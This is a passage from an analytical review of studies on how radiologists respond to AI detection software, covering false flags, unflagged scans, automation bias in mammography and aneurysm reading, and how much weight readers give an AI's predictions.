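| Result kept, no box | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) |
| Result deleted, no box | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) |
| Result kept, box | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) |

Without AI, radiologists correctly decided against a CT for about 49% of the falsely flagged patients. The false labels turned a net 60% to 71% of those correct decisions into errors. The eight images must have been hard to read, since the radiologists wanted a CT about half the time even without a label. The experiment therefore shows how a false flag affects a reader who is already in doubt, but it can't show how many radiologists would accept a flag on an image that looks plainly normal.

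The radiologists also had some reason to trust the labels, because 41 of the 49 patients labelled abnormal had cancer. That is a precision of 84%, compared with 21% for the bleed detector in the teleradiology study. On the correctly labelled cases, the radiologists did better in every AI session than without AI, so following the labels helped them far more often than it hurt them. In a department whose flags are mostly false, following them would cause the same kind of harm with much less of the benefit, unless the radiologists adjusted.

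Keeping the result on record made radiologists slightly more likely to accept a false flag (86.0%, compared with 80.5% when they expected the result to be deleted; p = 0.03). The analysis included five radiologists and eight cases, so the difference is about two readings out of 40. The corresponding difference for missed cancers was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with software when the disagreement is recorded, because agreeing seems safer if someone sues. Nobody could sue over a reading in this experiment, so the effect may be stronger in practice.

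When flagged images carried a box, radiologists recommended a CT for more of the patients whose cancers the labels had correctly flagged (p < 0.001). They also missed fewer of the cancers wrongly labelled normal, where no box appeared (20.7%, down from 33.0%; p = 0.04). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on flagged images and left more for the others. But both gains may be due to practice, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same images three times. For false flags, the improvement with a box could easily be chance (p = 0.19), although the paper's key points list it as a finding.

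Bernstein and colleagues call this a pilot study, and its results should be treated as preliminary. They dropped one radiologist from the analysis for suspecting the study's real purpose, and all six readers are among the paper's authors. Hearing each result read aloud also probably makes it harder to ignore than a coloured dot on a worklist. The rise in errors is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but its exact size is unreliable. False flags don't always have this effect. In a 2026 eye-tracking study, which the next section covers, specificity rose on falsely flagged cases.

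### False marks on brain arteries, and the reader's experience

The five radiologists in Bernstein's analysis were too few to show whether experience protects against false flags. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine readers at three levels of experience. The study used real software that marks suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that can burst) on MR images of the brain's arteries.

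Each reader assessed 20 patients twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten patients had at least one false mark, usually on a bend in an artery or on a harmless widening where a small branch begins. The other ten had only correct marks. Readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present) and said what follow-up they would advise. The first two columns below cover only the places the software falsely marked.

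| Readers, three per group | Rated "certainly not present", without and with AI | Follow-up MRIs advised, without and with AI | Sensitivity per aneurysm, without and with AI | Specificity per patient, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with 6–12 months of neuroradiology | 19 and 7 of 30 | 9 and 21 | 0.69 and 1.00 | 0.81 and 0.66 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 and 14 of 30 | 7 and 9 | 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.70 and 0.79 |
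| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 and 19 of 30 | 8 and 6 | 0.94 and 0.97 | 0.88 and 0.94 |

The share of false marks rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among the residents and stayed at 63.3% among the neuroradiologists. The small change in the middle group could have been due to chance.

The fall in the residents' specificity was not statistically significant. Many of their ratings may have moved only from "certainly not" to "likely not", which Kim and colleagues still count as a negative reading. A small loss of certainty can still matter to the patient. The residents advised 12 more follow-up MRIs for aneurysms that didn't exist, while their requests for catheter angiograms, which are invasive, stayed at one.

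The same residents gained the most from the software. With 12 aneurysms and three residents, the rise in sensitivity amounts to about 11 more correct detections, roughly one for each extra MRI. Most supervisors would accept that ratio, but it depends on an enriched test set in which half the patients had correct marks and no false ones. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of brain aneurysms at about 2%. At that rate, a resident who responded to marks the same way would order many more unnecessary scans for each additional aneurysm detected.

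Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. This fits Bernstein's result on keeping the AI output on record. A radiologist may be fairly sure that a flag is false and still order an MRI, so training people to recognise false flags wouldn't prevent all unnecessary follow-up.

Another reader study found much less effect. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* compared one junior and one senior radiologist with and without software that produced 1.62 false marks per patient. With the software, the junior's specificity fell from 71% to 68% and the senior's from 100% to 98%. Neither change was statistically significant, but a study with two readers can't rule out a modest effect. Trust may also help explain the difference from Kim's residents. Kim and colleagues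 first showed their readers five correctly marked cases to build confidence in the software, whereas readers who see one or two false marks in almost every patient have reason to become sceptical quickly.

There were only three neuroradiologists, and they were reading in their own specialty, so their results don't show that seniority is enough to protect against false flags. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which a later section covers, even very experienced readers followed wrong suggestions.

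### The time a false flag takes

A false flag takes up time even when the radiologist rejects it. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* compared reading times for head CTs on which radiologists reported no bleed. The median was 8 minutes 7 seconds for the 4,464 scans that the software had flagged and 6 minutes 53 seconds for the 52,281 it had not, a difference of 1 minute 14 seconds. The averages differed by 62 seconds. Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, cite the median difference as the time added by false flags.

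The scans themselves, rather than the flags, may account for part of that minute. In *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, a record of the study's data, Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) list artefacts, calcifications, areas of dead tissue and changes after surgery among the causes of false flags. A scan showing any of these probably takes longer to read whether or not software has flagged it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the flag on some of these scans and hide it on others, but the study only compared flagged scans with unflagged ones.

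Taken at face value, 62 seconds on each of the 4,464 falsely flagged scans adds up to about 77 hours of reading time over the 14 months of the study. The software correctly flagged 1,192 bleeds in the same period, so radiologists spent just under four minutes on false flags for each correct one. That time is well spent if the radiologist would otherwise have missed the bleed, but hard to justify if the radiologist would have found it anyway. The study can't show which was more common, because it used the radiologist's report to determine whether a scan showed a bleed.

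The software did not appear to save time on unflagged scans, which took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds, compared with 8 minutes 25 seconds for scans without a bleed before it was introduced. Averaged over flagged and unflagged scans, a negative reading took about 18 seconds longer than before. The two periods were more than seven months apart, so other changes may account for some of the increase.

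In Kim's experiment, by contrast, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI, even though half the patients had a false mark. The readers had one question to answer, and they looked at the software's marks before the original images. A radiologist reporting a head CT also has to search the scan for other abnormalities, so a flag for bleeding can shorten only part of the work.

### Whether false flags teach radiologists to dismiss true ones

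Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after too many false or unnecessary ones. Writers on radiology AI often assume it occurs. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a review, states that stroke software sends false alerts in up to 20% to 30% of cases, and that these contribute to alert fatigue and could delay treatment of real emergencies. It is plausible that false alerts cause fatigue, but their rate does not measure how often clinicians ignore true ones.

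There is better evidence that false flags make radiologists distrust the software. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in the national teleradiology practice whose reading times appear above. Only 12 thought that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable. Thirty-three trusted the software when its result matched theirs, but only two did when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 21 agreed that it found most bleeds, although its measured sensitivity in that practice was 75.6%.

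Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting*, describe radiologists in an emergency department who made the same misjudgement about software for detecting large vessel occlusion. They thought the software was inaccurate, although its overall accuracy was high and matched the manufacturer's claim. Most of its correct results were for patients without an occlusion, where it raised no alert. The radiologists noticed the alerts, a large share of which were false. Scaringi and colleagues recommend telling radiologists in advance what share of alerts will be false at their own hospital's prevalence.

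Such distrust can be reasonable. When only about one flag in five is right overall, and even fewer are right after the radiologist has found nothing, a radiologist who doubts a conflicting flag will usually be correct. Distrust becomes dangerous when it leads radiologists to dismiss flags without looking at the scan again. Del Gaizo's survey can't show whether that happens, because it asked about opinions and habits and did not observe anyone reading, but some of its answers suggest otherwise. Twenty of the 65 said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions, and 21 felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software. If the extra minute on falsely flagged scans is even partly due to the flags, the radiologists in this practice were still checking them.

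Counting dismissed flags is not enough to show how radiologists respond to false ones. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024) ran commercial software on chest radiographs from 1,506 patients at a German hospital. Radiologists had already reported the images without AI. Where a report and the software disagreed, two chest specialists who knew the software's result reviewed the images and agreed on a revised diagnosis.

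Across four types of finding, the software alone reported 1,116 positives, 1.7 times the 671 in the revised reports. It reported 2.8 times as many fractures, 2.4 times as many cases of pneumonia and 3.0 times as many lung nodules. For fluid around the lungs, it reported only 0.6 times as many, partly because small amounts show best from the side and the software works mainly from the frontal view. The specialists rejected 618 of roughly 940 marks for fracture, pneumonia or nodules, about two in three. Many of the rejected marks were easy to dismiss, such as a nipple shadow marked as a nodule or the surface of a shoulder joint marked as a fracture.

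This shows that experts with time to look again don't simply accept what the software reports. It can't show how many of the 618 rejections were wrong, because the study treated the specialists' verdict as correct and counted any real fracture they dismissed as a false flag. Kromrey and colleagues say that radiologists often overlook chest fractures and that the software's high count supports this, which would mean that some of the 189 rejected fracture marks were genuine.

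The teleradiology study also didn't directly measure how often radiologists dismissed true flags. In these studies of radiologists at work, such dismissal is mostly inferred. Dixon and colleagues measured it directly in students, and agreement with true alarms was only three percentage points lower among those whose alarm was often false. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the session lasted 80 trials and a radiologist may see false flags every day for years. Bernstein's and Kim's experiments were also too short, and their flags too often correct, to produce much fatigue.

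AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes a head CT study that comes closer to a measurement. Radiologists worked without AI in the first phase and with it in the second. Six radiologists reviewed every scan on which the radiologist's report and the software disagreed. If agreement counted as correct, the only bleeds that could appear as misses were those the software flagged and the radiologist did not report. Based on the published sensitivities of 98.6% and 98.9%, these made up 1.4% of bleeds without the software and 1.1% with it.

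If radiologists had looked again at each flag and recognised every true one, the second figure would have been close to zero. Some may have dismissed the flag, and others may have signed the report before it appeared. Respondents to Del Gaizo's survey also complained about this delay. The estimate is rough because the two phases covered different patients and the difference between them is small. It suggests that a true flag on a bleed the radiologist has overlooked often doesn't change the report, but it doesn't show that earlier false flags were the reason.

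## How radiologists respond when the software raises no flag

Any effect of the software on a radiologist's reading is harder to notice when it raises no flag, because the radiologist has no suggestion to accept or reject. Meyer calls this effect reliance. Over many scans, reliance can lead people to treat unflagged scans as free of disease, even though the software only prompted a review of the flagged ones.

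Radiologists can start reading unflagged scans less carefully without deciding to. Suppose a department uses the bleed detector that did best in Stockholm, where about 1 in 218 unflagged scans contained a bleed. A radiologist opens unflagged scans for weeks, finds nothing, and correctly concludes that they are almost always normal. Expecting the next one to be normal too, the radiologist scrolls through it a little faster, or takes a faint bright streak for an artefact without going back to it. This makes no difference on almost every scan, but when the software has missed a bleed, the radiologist is now more likely to miss it too. Unless a colleague rereads the scan or the patient gets worse, nobody finds out, and the radiologist goes on believing that unflagged scans are safe, which is hard to correct because it is very nearly true.

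Radiologists may miss more disease when it is rare, even if they have no particular faith in the software. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes an editorial by Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, who points out that misses rise as prevalence falls. Disease is less common in the large group of unflagged scans than in the small flagged group, so one would expect more misses there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites laboratory work by Kunar and colleagues in which accurate computer marks reduced the extra misses that come with rare disease, but inaccurate marks led people to miss more cancers.

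### Unflagged scans, unflagged regions and dismissed flags

A radiologist can clear a whole scan because it has no flag, and this situation has the most direct evidence. In Bernstein's experiment, radiologists missed far more lung cancers when the images were labeled "Normal". However, most flagging software shows nothing on a scan it passes, which may reassure a radiologist less than an explicit "Normal" label.

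A radiologist can also clear part of a scan because the software marked a different part. For example, a mark on the left breast can draw attention away from the right breast, which then gets a shorter look. The eye-tracking studies below found that readers look at less of the breast when they have AI marks. But the studies don't separately report the cancers that readers missed outside the marked regions, so they don't show whether looking at less causes harm.

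A radiologist may also stop searching after checking a flag and rejecting it. Triage flags seem especially likely to cause this, because in the United States they may not show a location. Suppose the software flags a head CT because of a small bleed, and the radiologist finds a calcification elsewhere that could have set it off. The radiologist assumes the calcification explains the flag and moves on, missing the bleed. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. A proper test would need scans with a false mark in one place and real, unmarked disease in another.

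Some diseases are outside the software's task. A bleed detector is not designed to find a brain tumour or a skull fracture, and the product described in the first section does not cover occlusions in M2, a risk that the FDA's letter on stroke software also raises. The software leaves a scan unflagged about as often when such a disease is present as when it is absent, so the missing flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds of that disease. A product's negative predictive value, however high, applies only to the disease it was built to detect. A radiologist who becomes less vigilant on an unflagged head CT is likely to do so for tumours as well as bleeds, since both appear on the same images.

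### Ten screening readers and 14 cancers the software missed

The most detailed experiment on missing flags comes from breast screening in the UK. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a camera to track the eyes of ten readers from the National Health Service's screening programme as they read 60 mammograms. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read every case without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit, which put a prompt on any region it scored 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100.

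Taib and colleagues chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It had correctly flagged 26 cancers and missed 14. Of the 20 mammograms without cancer, it had flagged 14 and left 6 unflagged. Pathology results or three years of follow-up established which women had cancer. The p-values for sensitivity and specificity come from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

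| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, 14 cancers the software missed | 71% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Median specificity, 14 falsely flagged cases | 21% | 39% | 0.004 |
| Fixations per second, cancers the software missed | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Length of each fixation, falsely flagged cases | 0.56 s | 0.54 s | below 0.01 |

These medians mean that a typical reader caught ten of 14 cancers without AI and five or six with it. If the test compared one pair of scores per reader, 0.002 is about the smallest p-value it can produce, so all ten readers apparently did worse with AI.

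The rise in specificity on falsely flagged cases seems to contradict Bernstein's result, in which false labels led radiologists to recommend more unnecessary scans. The kind of flag may explain the difference. Bernstein's radiologists saw the word "Abnormal", while Taib's readers saw a prompt with a score, which could be low. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram with three prompts, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something on it as suspicious without AI, but only two did with AI. A reader already worried about a shadow may well take a score of 35 out of 100 as reassurance. If so, some of the study's false flags served as weak evidence that the scan was normal.

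### What the readers' eyes did

Accounts of the study disagree about which cases had shorter fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot). AuntMinnie says it was the cancers that the software missed, as does the breast radiologist Pesapane in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* The abstract by Taib and colleagues says it was the falsely flagged cases. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the paper's discussion, which agrees with the abstract and describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts. So readers paused less often on missed cancers and more briefly on false flags. Correct results from the software did not change their fixations.

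Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate on missed cancers as reduced search effort. A drop fits that interpretation, but this one is tiny. Over a reading of 25 seconds, the median for cases with no prompts, a drop of 0.03 fixations per second amounts to less than one fixation. It is hard to see how that alone could make a typical reader miss four or five cancers out of 14.

Readers may instead have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless. Eye-tracking researchers distinguish search errors, in which the reader never looks at the lesion, from recognition errors, in which the reader looks at it too briefly to recognize it, and decision errors, in which the reader looks for long enough but still dismisses it. An average fixation rate for the whole case can't show which type of error occurred. The difference matters because telling radiologists to search unflagged scans thoroughly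 would do little to help one who sees the lesion but dismisses it because the software didn't flag it.

### How far the result carries over to screening

With AI, the readers recalled fewer women for further tests in both groups of cases. The recall rate fell from 71% to 39% for the missed cancers and from 79% to 61% for the falsely flagged women. A general reluctance to recall women would lower sensitivity and raise specificity in this way, even if the readers had no special response to a missing flag.

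*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar effect. In its test set, which also had far more cancer than normal, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut reading time by 38%. AI may therefore make readers generally more reluctant to recall patients, perhaps because most of its output is reassuring. In Taib's study, however, recalls fell further for the missed cancers than for the false flags, which suggests that the missing prompt had some effect of its own. The change in recalls for the 26 correctly prompted cancers would be a better test, because general reluctance could not be the explanation if those recalls held steady or rose.

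Another weakness is that every reader worked without AI in the first round. Practice on the same images would normally help readers find cancers, so it probably didn't cause such a large fall. But readers may have tired of the task, or may have decided after the first round that they were recalling too many women. Having half of them start with AI would have dealt with this.

A missing flag was also far less informative in the test set than it is in a clinic. The software gave a negative result for 20 cases, and 14 of them (70%) had cancer, compared with 67% of the whole set, so a negative result made cancer slightly more likely, if anything. Readers who let it reassure them were following a habit that is usually sound in screening, where nearly all unflagged mammograms are normal. The experiment is therefore useful for studying how much readers rely on the software, but it provides very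 little evidence of how many cancers a screening programme would miss as a result.

Enriching a test set with cancers also changes how radiologists read without AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the original screening assessments of the same women. Readers who expect cancer recall more women. Taib's readers may therefore have caught more of the 14 cancers unaided than they would have in routine practice, which would leave more room for their detection rate to fall when the software raised no flag.

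Fourteen cancers is a small number, and a different 14 could give a noticeably larger or smaller fall. The study used one company's software, and its readers had little experience of working with AI. More experience might teach them to search cases without a prompt properly, or it might make them trust the software more. AuntMinnie calls the experiment a pilot, and Taib and colleagues ask for caution in interpreting the results. The study is still good evidence that a missing prompt can lead experienced readers to miss cancers they would otherwise have caught, but its figure of 32 percentage points is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

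### Less of the breast examined, with better accuracy

A year earlier, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues reported a similar experiment with a much better result in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve breast screening radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, both with and without software that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

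| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |

The area under the ROC curve improved clearly, but the gains in sensitivity and specificity could have been due to chance. The area under the curve measures how well readers' suspicion ratings separate women with cancer from women without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

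With AI, readers looked longer at the cancers and covered about a seventh less of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and for most of their cases it probably was. Even without AI, fixations covered only about a ninth of the breast, and the radiologists still found most of the cancers, so covering less doesn't necessarily mean reading carelessly. But paying more attention to the marked regions leaves less for the rest of the breast. This does no harm if the rest is healthy, but radiologists may miss a cancer there that the software did not mark.

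In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, Gommers says that a low score "likely reassured radiologists" and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. Taib and colleagues treat this same response as a hazard. Gommers acknowledges that overreliance could lead to missed cancers, but suggests that the risk of wrong AI information is relatively low because AI performs as well as radiologists in several studies. That isn't very reassuring, because the radiologists in her study missed 18% of the cancers when they worked without AI, and software that only matched them could miss a similar share.

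Pesapane compares Taib's result with another study, published a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. He attributes the difference to the human reader, but the choice of cases is a simpler explanation for much of it. Taib's headline figure covers only cancers that the software missed, while the favourable results cover all the cancers in a test set, most of which good software will mark. Software can therefore help a reader find more of the cancers it marks while causing them to miss more of the others. A later section covers the net effect.

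There is some evidence that readers correct the software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which a second reader sees the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. This counts against the idea that radiologists always defer to software. But the result combines missed cancers with false flags. The AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so many of its errors were probably false flags, which Taib's readers also handled fairly well.

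### The same effect in older mammography software

Long before the current software, screening clinics used computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked possible cancers on mammograms. In an experiment published in 2004, Alberdi and colleagues studied what happened when those marks were wrong. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) summarise the early finding that incorrect prompts caused readers to miss cancers they had read correctly unaided. Taib's result therefore replicates this finding with newer software and eye tracking, and the effect does not depend on anything particular to modern AI.

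Later work by Povyakalo and colleagues suggests that the loss is uneven across readers. According to Roy and colleagues, CAD raised sensitivity by 0.016 for the readers who were worst at telling cancer from normal tissue and lowered it by 0.145 for the six who were best. An average over all readers would largely hide this difference. The pattern makes sense because strong readers would catch more of the cancers that the software misses if they didn't rely on it, while weak readers would miss many of them anyway.

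Six readers is a small group. If researchers pick the best readers by their unaided scores, some will have had a lucky session, and their next scores will tend to be lower with or without CAD. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but a department still shouldn't assume that its most skilled radiologists are safe from this effect.

### The proposal of "AI omission trust"

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call this problem "AI omission trust", which they define as treating the absence of an AI alert as positive evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of what the clinician knows about how often the software misses disease. The concept is part of their framework for evaluating clinical decision support, which they built from a review of 52 publications.

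The argument for concern about missing alerts has three parts. Someone who trusts a detector to catch disease will reasonably infer from a missing alert that there is none, and more trust makes the inference stronger. A busy or tired clinician also wants a reason to stop searching, and a negative result provides one. Finally, the resulting errors are hard to trace, because the record shows that a clinician missed a diagnosis but shows no AI recommendation that contributed to it.

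Karraz and Shahin describe the concept as hypothesised and illustrate it with a thought experiment rather than data. In their example, a hospital uses software that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest radiographs. When the software flags a region, the radiologist must record an independent opinion before seeing the finding. When it flags nothing, this requirement does not apply, and a nodule among the missed 5% goes unnoticed.

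They say this differs from automation bias, which they limit to recommendations the software actively makes. But Mosier and Skitka's account and the FDA's guidance both already include errors of omission in automation bias, so the proposal mostly gives those errors a new name. The name may still be useful if it gets people to study errors of omission, which receive less attention than false flags do.

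Karraz and Shahin's claim that the usual remedy cannot work is weaker. They argue that a missing alert offers no point at which to demand an independent opinion, but a department could demand one on every scan, before the radiologist learns whether there is a flag. The rule would have to cover every scan, because radiologists could otherwise tell which scans had flags. Experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* support this approach. Participants who searched each mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start.

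In Gérard and Manzey's experiment, a few misses sharply reduced reliance, so it is also unproven that people relax regardless of what they know about the software's misses. Radiologists may lack this protection against over-reliance only because they rarely find out about a miss.

A radiologist who trusts the software more is less likely to find disease it has missed, so it is plausible that the danger to patients with missed disease grows with trust. It doesn't follow that better software, which clinicians may trust more, is more dangerous for patients as a whole, because it also misses disease in fewer of them.

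Taib's figures can illustrate this roughly. Suppose the software misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers would catch 71% of those unaided but only 39% with AI. Relying on the software then makes readers miss about three more cancers. Now suppose improved software misses only 4, and readers trust it so completely that they miss all 4. They would have caught 71% of those unaided, so reliance again makes them miss about three more. The loss barely changes even though trust has gone from partial to total. If the improved software's misses are also harder for people to see, as is probably the case, the loss is smaller still.

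The claim is more plausible when the software's accuracy falls behind radiologists' trust in it. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns in an editorial quoted by Hall that radiologists used to good performance may overlook a change after an update to the mammography machine or the AI. The gap is more permanent for diseases the software isn't designed to detect. Improving a bleed detector doesn't help it find tumours, so if a radiologist's growing trust extends to the whole scan, the number of missed tumours can only rise.

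## What determines how much weight a radiologist gives a flag

A radiologist reading a flagged scan has to combine how likely the disease was before anyone looked, what they can see on the images, and the flag. If these are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for the radiologist's findings and one for the flag.

Real readers may let the flag influence them too much or too little. Economists describe this by attaching a weight to each part of the calculation, which is easiest to write in logarithms:

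$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{flag's likelihood ratio}) + d \cdot \log(\text{odds after own reading})$$

This is Bayes' rule when both weights equal 1. A reader underweights the flag when $b$ is below 1 and overweights it when $b$ is above 1.

Suppose a patient's symptoms and a faint bright streak on a head CT leave the radiologist 10% sure of a bleed, which is odds of 1 to 9. The hospital uses the Erlangen detector. A flag from it multiplies the odds by about 9.6, and the absence of a flag divides them by about 47. In the table, $d$ stays at 1 and only the weight on the software changes.

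| Weight on the software ($b$) | Chance of a bleed after a flag | Chance of a bleed after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (underweighting) | 17% | 3.9% |
| 1 (correct) | 52% | 0.2% |
| 2 (overweighting) | 91% | 0.005% |

A radiologist who gives a flag a weight of 2 treats it as two separate flags that agree. A large experiment estimated a weight of 0.26 for practising radiologists.

These errors matter to the patient only if they change what the radiologist does. Suppose radiologists act whenever they estimate a probability above one in three. They should then act on this patient's flag, but a radiologist who underweights it estimates only 17% and does nothing. A radiologist who overweights it acts correctly on this patient, but would also act on a flagged patient whose probability was 1% before the flag, estimating 48% when the correct figure is 9%.

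### When the software and the radiologist see the same streak

The correct row of the table is right only if the software's errors are unrelated to the radiologist's, which is unlikely because both work from the same image. If the streak is what made the radiologist suspicious, and the software often flags such streaks whether or not they are blood, the flag adds little to what the radiologist already knows. If the software flags streaks like this one only twice as often when they are blood as when they are not, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the chance of a bleed is 18%. A radiologist who multiplies by the full 9.6 counts the same streak twice and gets 52%, while the radiologist who underweights the flag gets 17%, which is close to correct only by coincidence.

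The Stockholm comparison of bleed detectors suggests how large the discount can be. After a negative first reading, a flag from product B meant about a 3% chance of a bleed, but a reader who used the product's overall likelihood ratio of about 25 would estimate 14%. For Aidoc's product, the same mistake gives 36% instead of about 30%, which hardly matters. A radiologist can't work out the right discount from sensitivity and specificity, because neither measures whether the software's errors occur on the same scans as the reader's.

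### How 227 radiologists weighted an AI model

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues estimated these weights in an experiment with professional radiologists (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The paper first appeared in June 2023, and the figures here come from the August 2026 revision.

The 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through teleradiology companies, read chest radiographs from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they set its probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI model's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which made four conditions. In one group, 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four, at least two weeks apart, and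 the last 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Five chest specialists supplied the reference answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with expert opinion rather than with a biopsy or a later diagnosis.

The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. On these, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. A statistical combination of the model and the radiologists reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the model alone. Seeing the model's probabilities moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the model's, but on average did not make them more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which was never an input to the model, reduced their error by 4%.

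The average is flat because gains in some cases cancel out losses in others. Radiologists did better with AI when the model predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was intermediate. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better with AI, while those who had been confident that nothing was there did worse.

Underweighting can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the truth than one who doesn't move. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the radiologists were also treating the model's prediction as independent of their own reading, which can send them in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, and for one patient the radiologist puts the probability at 60% and the model puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above the base rate, a radiologist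 who treats the model as an independent source would take its prediction as support and, giving it full weight, go up to 85%. But both estimates are based on the same image, so the model's lower one is more likely a reason to come down.

The data fit this account. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the model as independent would move the radiologist in the wrong direction, and radiologists' error in these cases was 0.042 higher with AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 25.1% where it would move them in the right direction and not too far, their error was 0.095 lower with AI. In the rest, where it would move them in the right direction but possibly too far, their error was 0.032 higher.

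In the best-fitting version of the weighting formula, radiologists ignore the overlap between the model's information and their own, and give the model a weight of 0.26, against 0.88 for their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this low weight on the model "automation neglect". The estimate uses only the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI.

The estimated underweighting depends on the version of the formula. The weight of 0.26 applies to the model's full likelihood ratio, with no discount for overlap. A radiologist who discounted correctly for overlap would also have a weight below 1 on that scale, for the same reason that the reader at 17% in the head CT example was nearly right. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the overlap first, the weight was 0.53, although this version fitted the data much worse. Radiologists underweighted the model in both versions,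 but saying they gave it a quarter of the weight it deserved would overstate how much.

Open distrust doesn't seem to be the reason. Before starting, the radiologists saw the model's performance figures and its output on fifty example patients, and in a survey afterward only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate. Unlike users of ordinary flagging software, they saw probabilities. With a yes-or-no flag, a radiologist can't tell a confident prediction from a middling one, and the middling predictions were the harmful ones.

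### Whether experience predicts who benefits

In the same experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 of the experiment's radiologists on 15 chest findings. None of years of experience, subspecialty or familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted how much AI helped. An earlier systematic review, *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, cites several studies in which less experienced readers gained more and others in which experienced readers did.

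Part of the confusion may come from mixing up how often radiologists follow software with how much they benefit from it. Experienced readers may well follow it less often, as the neuroradiologists did in the aneurysm study, but they don't necessarily benefit more. A senior radiologist who discounts every flag avoids the software's mistakes but also loses its corrections, so the net effect depends on how often each occurs.

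Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, suggests that radiologists may gain more from AI if they know when they are likely to be wrong. He reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and measured calibration, or how close a radiologist's average confidence was to their accuracy without AI. Average accuracy across the 15 findings was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 percentage points more from AI. Among those with similar calibration, radiologists one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 points more.

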